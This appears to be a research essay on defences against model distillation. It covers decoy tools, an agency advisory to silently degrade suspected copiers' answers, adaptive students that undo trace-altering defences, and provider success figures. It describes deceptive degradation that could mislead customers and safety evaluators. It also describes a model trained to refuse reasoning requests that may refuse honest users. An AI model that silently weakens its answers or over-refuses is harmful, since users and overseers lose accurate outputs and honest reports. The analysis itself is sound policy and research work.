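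The code shows that Anthropic built this mechanism, but not how widely the company used it. The decoys required several conditions, including a switch that Anthropic controls remotely, and applied only when Claude Code's command-line program connected directly to Anthropic. The programmers also found a second mechanism, limited to Anthropic's own staff, that replaced the text between tool calls with a summary and let the server restore the original later.

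No published test measures how decoy tools affect honest customers. The extra definitions take up space in the model's instructions, and the model might try to call a tool that doesn't exist. Decoys could also mislead researchers who record sessions to study how agents behave. The programmers thought that anyone serious about copying could get around the setting within about an hour of reading the code. If so, the decoys would mostly affect people who had no reason to look for them.

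### The US agencies' advice

US government agencies now support secretly changing models' answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. One of its three main recommendations is to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts".

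According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies suggest that providers respond to suspected campaigns by varying responses, limiting the depth of reasoning, reaching correct information by different routes, and making the style inconsistent. Providers can also send suspected operators to a weaker model without telling them, and can alter responses without notice once they have confirmed that the activity is malicious. The agencies add that providers should inform AI safety researchers and third-party evaluators when models change.

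How certain the provider must be before it acts matters, and accounts of the advice differ on this. The advisory's opening summary refers to "suspected" attempts. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, writes that the changes are for "high-confidence" malicious requests. Help Net Security describes two levels of certainty, but its version allows a secret switch to a weaker model even at the lower level, where suspects are more likely to include honest customers.

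Some of the warning signs also describe legitimate work. The agencies recommend looking for accounts that run day and night, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use, and groups of accounts that act together. An automated safety evaluation can do all three. Notifying evaluators would help those the provider knows, but not auditors who test through ordinary accounts. If the provider made only a general announcement that the model had changed, evaluators would not know which of their results to discard.

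The intended targets may also notice the degradation. According to the NSA, CISA, and FBI, the accused companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. To detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, someone would need to send about 1,100 questions with known answers through the suspect account and as many through an unaffected one. This estimate uses the standard formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A laboratory that collects millions of replies can easily send 2,200 test questions, whereas a small firm with one account would have no reason to try and nothing to compare its results with.

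### Most flags can be wrong

A provider that acts against suspected copiers will also hit some honest customers. How many depends on three rates: the share of requests that are extraction attempts, $\pi$; the share of those attempts that the classifier detects, $d$; and the share of honest requests that it flags by mistake, $f$. The share of flags that are correct is then

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

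Suppose a million requests include 100 extraction attempts, and the classifier detects 99% of attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests. It catches 99 attempts and flags about 1,000 honest requests, so only 9% of its flags are correct. The table shows how that share changes if attempts are more common.

| Attempts per million requests | Attempts flagged | Honest requests flagged | Flags that are correct |
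|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |

All three rates are assumptions. Anthropic's figure of fewer than 0.1% of organisations can't be used for any of them, because Anthropic was estimating how many organisations the limits on model development would affect, not how often a classifier makes mistakes. The large providers don't publish their total traffic, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to the truth. In the first row, the classifier could make no more than about 11 mistakes per million requests, or 0.001%, for 90% of its flags to be correct.

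Judging whole accounts is more accurate than judging single requests. At these rates, a copier who sends 1,000 extraction requests from one account triggers about 990 flags, while an honest customer who sends as many requests triggers one on average. A provider that waited for 20 flags would catch the copier and almost never act against the honest customer, but acting on the first flag would affect 63% of honest customers with that many requests.

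This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that the mistakes fall at random. A teacher who asks a model to criticise worked solutions all day may set off the same classifier every time. Copiers also spread out their traffic. Anthropic describes proxy services that resell access to Claude and distribute requests across networks of fraudulent accounts and several cloud platforms. If ordinary customers buy from the same resellers, a single account may carry both their requests and a copier's.

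The harm from a false alarm depends on whether the customer knows about it. If the provider refuses 1,000 honest requests, some of those customers will complain, and the provider can use their complaints to correct the classifier. If it silently gives them worse answers, few will notice and fewer will know why, so the provider loses one of the best ways to find out how often it is wrong.

### Refusal, fallback and silent degradation

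A provider that has flagged a request can refuse it, pass it openly to a weaker model, or secretly make the answer worse.

| | Visible refusal | Visible fallback | Silent degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | The customer knows that the provider withheld an answer | The customer knows that a weaker model answered | The customer takes a weakened answer for the model's best |
| An honest customer flagged by mistake | Gets nothing, but can complain | Gets a usable answer and can complain | Gets a worse answer and has no reason to complain |
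| Outside evaluation | Evaluators can count refusals, but can't measure the model's ability on those questions | Evaluators can separate the two models if the switch is clearly recorded | Evaluators mix the two without knowing it |
| Deterrence | The copier gets no data but learns what triggers a refusal | The copier gets weaker data and learns what triggers the switch | The copier may train on bad data until a quality check reveals it |

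Even visible measures make evaluation harder, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes for Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch only in a log separate from the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. Customers who connected their own software to the model received a refusal, unless they chose to have Opus 4.8 retry the request.

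The evaluators then had to decide how to score the questions that Fable refused. Vals AI, which tests models on a range of benchmarks, published scores for two methods. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.6% when every refusal counted as a failure, so Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to about 38% of all the questions. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, so an average over many subjects would have hidden the problem.

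Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, showed a similar effect. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. Those tasks may also have been harder, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the difference between the two models.

If the degradation had been silent, Vals AI would have had one score to publish instead of two, with no sign that it mixed normal and degraded answers. Such a mistake would be most serious in a test of dangerous skills. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of cyberattack tasks, but the provider mistakes the evaluator for someone trying to copy the model and weakens its answers, so the evaluator measures 20%. The evaluator would report that the model gives attackers little help, while an attacker whose account the provider did not suspect could use it at full strength.

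Trying to detect copiers can also drive evaluators away. Anthropic required every user of Fable to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning with private questions, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

The case for silent degradation is stronger on deterrence. A copier who is refused immediately tries another account or phrasing, while one who is deceived may train on bad data for weeks. That advantage lasts only until the copier tests the data, and the agencies report that the largest copiers already do. After that, silent degradation deceives only people who never test, including most honest customers.

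A provider can also limit what a copier learns from visible measures without deceiving anyone. It could restrict an account after a pattern of suspicious requests and say so, without revealing which requests it flagged. It could delay the notice by a few hours so that the sender can't match it to a particular phrasing, as long as it withheld answers in the meantime rather than quietly weakening them. An honest customer would then know that something was wrong and could appeal, and an evaluator would know which results to discard.

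## Do the defences hold when the student adapts?

A provider that accepts some damage to its model's honesty or readability needs a defence that hinders copiers. Most studies of altered reasoning traces measured this by training a student on all the traces equally and testing it straight afterwards. Real copiers who know of the defence can instead train an adaptive student, which means adjusting the training to counter it, for example by relying on the more useful traces or training the student further.

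### A game between provider and copier

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, describe the contest as a game in which the provider moves first. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the original teacher's probabilities for each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ the altered probabilities of the model that the provider releases. The copier can discard some replies and give others more weight, so the student effectively trains on a third distribution, $\pi_{\text{eff}}$. If $v(x,y)$ is how much training on a reply helps the student, the game is

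$$\inf_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\ \sup_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\ y\sim\pi_{\text{eff}}}\left[v(x,y)\right]$$

subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{rel}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{eff}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{rel}})\le\rho$$

The provider looks for the release that is least useful to a copier who makes the best use of it. The first limit, the utility constraint $\varepsilon$, keeps the released model close to the original. The second, $\rho$, applies to the copier, who can select from the replies but can't invent new ones. A passive student, which trains on all the replies equally, has a $\rho$ of zero.

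The utility constraint is an average over prompts, so it protects safe behaviour less than it seems to. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 nats and one prompt in 1,000 is a harmful request. An alteration that affected only the replies to harmful requests could change them by 10 nats each, and 3 nats are enough to reduce a 95% refusal rate to zero. No provider would do this on purpose, but a test of average quality might not reveal it.

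Allouah and colleagues prove that each side's best response has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\lambda v}, \qquad \pi_{\text{eff}} \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}\,e^{\eta v}$$

The provider makes useful replies rarer, and the copier gives more weight to those that remain. Putting the first formula into the second gives $\pi_{\text{eff}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(\eta-\lambda)v}$. A copier who sets $\eta$ equal to $\lambda$ would therefore undo the defence completely if both sides measured usefulness the same way and the copier had unlimited data.

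Weighting the traces shrinks the copier's effective sample, which matters when data is limited. Suppose a batch of six traces contains two clear ones with a value of 1 and four garbled ones with a value of −1. With $\eta = 1$, the clear traces' share of the total weight rises from 33% to 79%. But by the usual formula for effective sample size, the weighted batch is equivalent to about three equally weighted traces, so the copier needs about twice as many replies. Weighting also can't recover a kind of trace that never appears in the data.

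### A cheap defence that mixes two models

Antidistillation Sampling fits this framework. It is roughly the provider's best response when $v$ measures how far training on a reply would improve a stand-in student. Estimating this for every token is slow, so Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper measure of usefulness, the gap between the teacher's and the stand-in's log-probabilities for a reply. The best response then becomes a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities together:

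$$\pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\gamma}\ \pi_{\text{stu}}^{\,\gamma}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{stu}}$ is the stand-in student and $\gamma$ is its share of the mixture. In practice, the provider applies the formula one token at a time.

Suppose the teacher gives the next step of a clever solution a probability of 90% and a clumsier step 10%, while the stand-in gives them 10% and 90%. With $\gamma = 0.65$, a setting that Allouah and colleagues tested, the clever step falls to 34%. A nonsense word that is very unlikely under both models stays very unlikely. The mixture therefore suppresses steps that are likely only under the teacher, without the strings of repeated words that Antidistillation Sampling can produce.

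However, the mixture also moves the teacher's refusal rate towards the stand-in's. If the teacher would begin a refusal 95% of the time and the stand-in 50%, the same formula gives the mixture a rate of 74%. This figure is calculated rather than measured, since the main experiments cover mathematics and trace quality. It suggests that a provider should choose a stand-in that refuses as reliably as the teacher, or switch the mixture off when the teacher starts to refuse.

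### How much careful weighting recovers

The experiments followed Savani and colleagues' set-up, with a DeepSeek teacher, a Qwen stand-in and a Llama student, on GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column compares how long the teacher took to write its answers with and without a defence.

| Problems and defence | Teacher accuracy (%) | Passive student (%) | Adaptive student (%) | Time |
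|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, Antidistillation Sampling | 82.1 | 34.3 | 51.5 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 81.6 | 39.3 | 49.5 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.0× |
| MATH, Antidistillation Sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3× |

Against Antidistillation Sampling, a student that adapted by weighting the traces was about 50% more accurate than the passive student on both GSM8K (a gain of 17 percentage points) and MATH (4.5 points). Against the product of experts, the relative gains were 26% on GSM8K and 44% on MATH. Weighting the traces made almost no difference when the teacher had no defence, so the gains came from undoing the defence rather than from a better way of training.

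By subtraction, Antidistillation Sampling lowered the passive student's GSM8K score by 23 points and the adaptive student's by only 5, about as much as it lowered the teacher's. In Dao and colleagues' tests with the same teacher and student, the student scored 43.5% on GSM8K before any distillation. Compared with that baseline, training on the defended traces made the passive student worse, but the adaptive student still gained about eight points.

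Antidistillation Sampling also no longer outperformed the product of experts, which takes less compute. The adaptive student scored two points lower on GSM8K against the product of experts, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure which defence did better. The product of experts also produced traces that were easier to follow. A language model rated whether each step was identifiable, relevant and checkable, and its scores for these traces were closer to those for the undefended teacher's than its scores for Antidistillation Sampling's were. One person rated 30 of the traces without knowing their origin and largely agreed with the model. On the same criteria, Allouah and colleagues found that Ma and colleagues' trace rewriting can cause a significant loss of quality, although Ma's own judges had rated the rewritten traces almost as highly as the originals.

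Results from these students may still understate what a copier can recover, because the students only reweighted traces they already had. They didn't ask new questions, choose better prompts or repair the text. Reweighting helped much more than filtering out bad traces, but the copier needs some reliable examples of the target task to judge which traces are useful. Such examples are easy to find for school mathematics but harder to find for open-ended work such as legal advice.

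### Reinforcement learning after a defended start

A copier can also follow distillation with reinforcement learning, and Javaheri and colleagues expect capable copiers to do so. For their September 2026 paper, they trained several models on the same mathematics questions, using distillation or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy than distillation in every model but one. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did better than either alone, though they had the resources to test this only in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

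They then tested Antidistillation Sampling with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student. The three strengths they used lowered the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level. A teacher that normally gets 60% right would fall to 54%, 42% and about 8%.

The altered traces held the student back when the researchers tested it immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings almost caught up with a student trained on normal traces. They also did better than a student given reinforcement learning without distillation, so the copier still gained from the altered traces. At the highest strength, the student stayed behind, which Javaheri and colleagues attribute to its very bad teacher. They think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept, so none of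 the three settings would be both usable and effective.

This evidence covers one defence and one very small student, tested on mathematics. Javaheri and colleagues also warn that some Qwen models respond to reinforcement learning in ways that other model families do not, and the student here was a Qwen model. They checked their wider claims on other models, but a larger student from another family would be a better test of the defence itself.

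### Why a weak start can be enough

In reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The student can answer poorly at first, but it has to get an answer right occasionally for training to have anything to reinforce.

In a simplified model, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a constant. This is exact when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a KL penalty keeps the student close to where it started. The table assumes a constant of 100.

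| Chance of a correct answer at the start | At least one correct in eight attempts | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 96% |
| 10% | 57% | 92% |
| 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 1% |

A defence that halves the student's starting accuracy from 20% to 10% leaves it only four points behind after training. To have a lasting effect, the defence must make correct answers so rare that the student almost never finds one. Javaheri and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since only the setting that ruined the teacher had an effect that persisted.

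A student's accuracy straight after distillation can also be a poor measure of what it has learned. Suppose one student has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems, while another has a 50% chance on 20 of them and no chance on the rest. Both have 10% accuracy, but given 50 attempts at each problem, the first will solve nearly all of them and the second only 20. Reinforcement learning can therefore build on correct solutions to far more problems with the first student.

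Pass@k is the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation raised pass@k more than reinforcement learning did when $k$ was large, but reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy more. Distillation gives the student more ways of solving problems, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to use the ones that work. A defence that only makes the student unreliable may leave those extra ways in place.

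The same reasoning helps explain why summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 were enough to improve students' reasoning in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments. Reasoning rebuilt from a summary doesn't have to match what the teacher wrote, as long as it leads the student to a correct answer often enough. A provider could leave more out of its responses, but Javaheri and colleagues point out that a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a copier. They suggest that defences may work better if they look at many requests together.

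Reinforcement learning doesn't help every copier overcome the defences, because it takes a lot of computing power and works best where a program can check the answer. Someone who spends a few dollars on copying a medical model is unlikely to follow up with a large training run, and no program can easily check whether advice to a grieving person is good. Even on checkable tasks, the gap may not close completely. In OpenAI's study, exact traces kept an advantage on cyber skills at the largest budget.

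### What the providers' figures measure

Outsiders have recovered hidden reasoning in practice. OpenAI confirmed in a September 2026 statement that methods reported by independent researchers were real, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published figures for how well they now prevent this.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that distillers are harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. The company restricts how reasoning data can move between accounts, blocks suspicious requests with a two-stage classifier, and bans or limits accounts that persist. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, quotes a false-positive rate of less than 0.1%.

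The 90 to 99% fall that Anthropic reports is in reasoning tokens extracted on its own platform, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains. It doesn't show whether copiers have given up or moved to another provider. It also depends on Anthropic detecting extraction. If copiers used to take 100 units of data, all of which Anthropic detected, and now take 25, of which it detects 5, the company would report a fall of 95% when the true fall was 75%.

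The remaining data could still be useful. In an earlier post, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges by three laboratories. One percent of that is 160,000, about ten times the number of steps in Lù and Reddy's training set for web tasks. This gives only a sense of scale, because the two Anthropic figures count different things. A 99% cut would hurt a laboratory that wants a general-purpose rival much more than someone who wants one skill. It would also make altered traces harder to exploit, since a copier who weights them needs more data.

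Unlike the method in the antidistillation experiments, Anthropic's mostly blocks requests and leaves the text of other answers alone, so the damage falls on customers whom the classifier flags by mistake. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, which means an honest customer may pay without getting an answer. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that some developers had to change their software to fit the new restrictions, and that Anthropic doesn't know how long its defences will hold against new techniques.

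OpenAI's figures come from a test using automated attacks that adjusted to the model's responses, not from real traffic. In November 2026, it reported that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning from the current request, success fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* adds that the attackers had no access to the model's inner workings and that the results combine attacks by six models.

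An adaptive test is more convincing than one with a fixed list of prompts, because a defence can easily learn to block known prompts. But this test adapts only the attack on the interface, and doesn't include a student that makes better use of whatever the copier obtains. If the 0.2% applied to each attempt, 10,000 attempts would still recover about 20 traces, compared with 5,400 before. A copier would have to keep enough accounts open to make those attempts, which OpenAI's account bans are meant to prevent.

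Part of the improvement comes from training the model to refuse requests for its reasoning. The model could also refuse honest users who ask how it reached an answer, because they may be hard to distinguish from someone trying to extract the reasoning trace. A test that includes only attacks can't measure how often this happens.

Both companies measured their own defences, and no independent group has confirmed the results. Neither figure measures the quality of the resulting copies. A 99% fall in extracted reasoning could leave the copy much worse or nearly as good, depending on how much the copier can learn from visible answers and later training. Javaheri and colleagues' experiments suggest that copiers can learn a lot this way, at least in mathematics. A provider could test this by training one student on what copiers could collect before the new safeguards and another on what they can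 collect now, giving both the same reinforcement learning, and comparing them.

### Does raising the cost buy time?

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives behind distillation, even if they materially raise its cost or substantially lower the quality of the copies. It concludes that governments might need broader policy tools.

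Whether a defence deters copying depends on what the copier would do otherwise. Suppose developing a capability independently costs 100 and copying it costs 10. A defence that triples the cost of copying to 30 makes it much less attractive, but still far cheaper than independent development. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA, and FBI describe distillation as the core of the accused companies' development strategy and say it shortens their work considerably. They also say these companies switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that some buyers avoid the providers by purchasing records of other people's conversations, which controls on new accounts cannot recall.

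IAPS, an AI policy think tank, argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that companies' defences are necessary but cannot impose consequences that would change a copier's incentives. It calls for action by the US government and Congress. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) proposes directing sanctions at industrial-scale fraud and leaving distillation itself legal, because any customer can turn a model's outputs into training data. He adds that undistillable models, even if companies could make them, would protect two or three leading laboratories but harm every other developer.

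A defence can be worth having even if it stops no one permanently, because raising the cost of copying a capability delays its spread. A year's delay before a hacking skill spreads, for example, gives software companies a year to fix the flaws it would exploit. In the framework of *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), people acquire a capability when its value to them exceeds its cost, and the cost of reproducing it tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, so more and more people find it worth acquiring.

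If the cost of copying halves every year, a defence that doubles it delays each copier by one year. A defence that multiplies the cost by $m$ delays them by $\log_2 m$ years, so a tenfold increase delays them by 3.3 years. Sytsma does not give these figures, and real costs may fall faster or slower.

How long a defence delays copying depends on how much it raises the cost of the cheapest route still open to the copier. Suppose a provider makes hidden reasoning ten times as expensive to extract, but a copier can get an equally good student from visible answers and reinforcement learning for 20% more than extraction used to cost. The delay is then about three months, rather than the 3.3 years implied by the tenfold increase. Honest customers would face false alarms, missing explanations and altered answers for as long as the provider kept the defence running.
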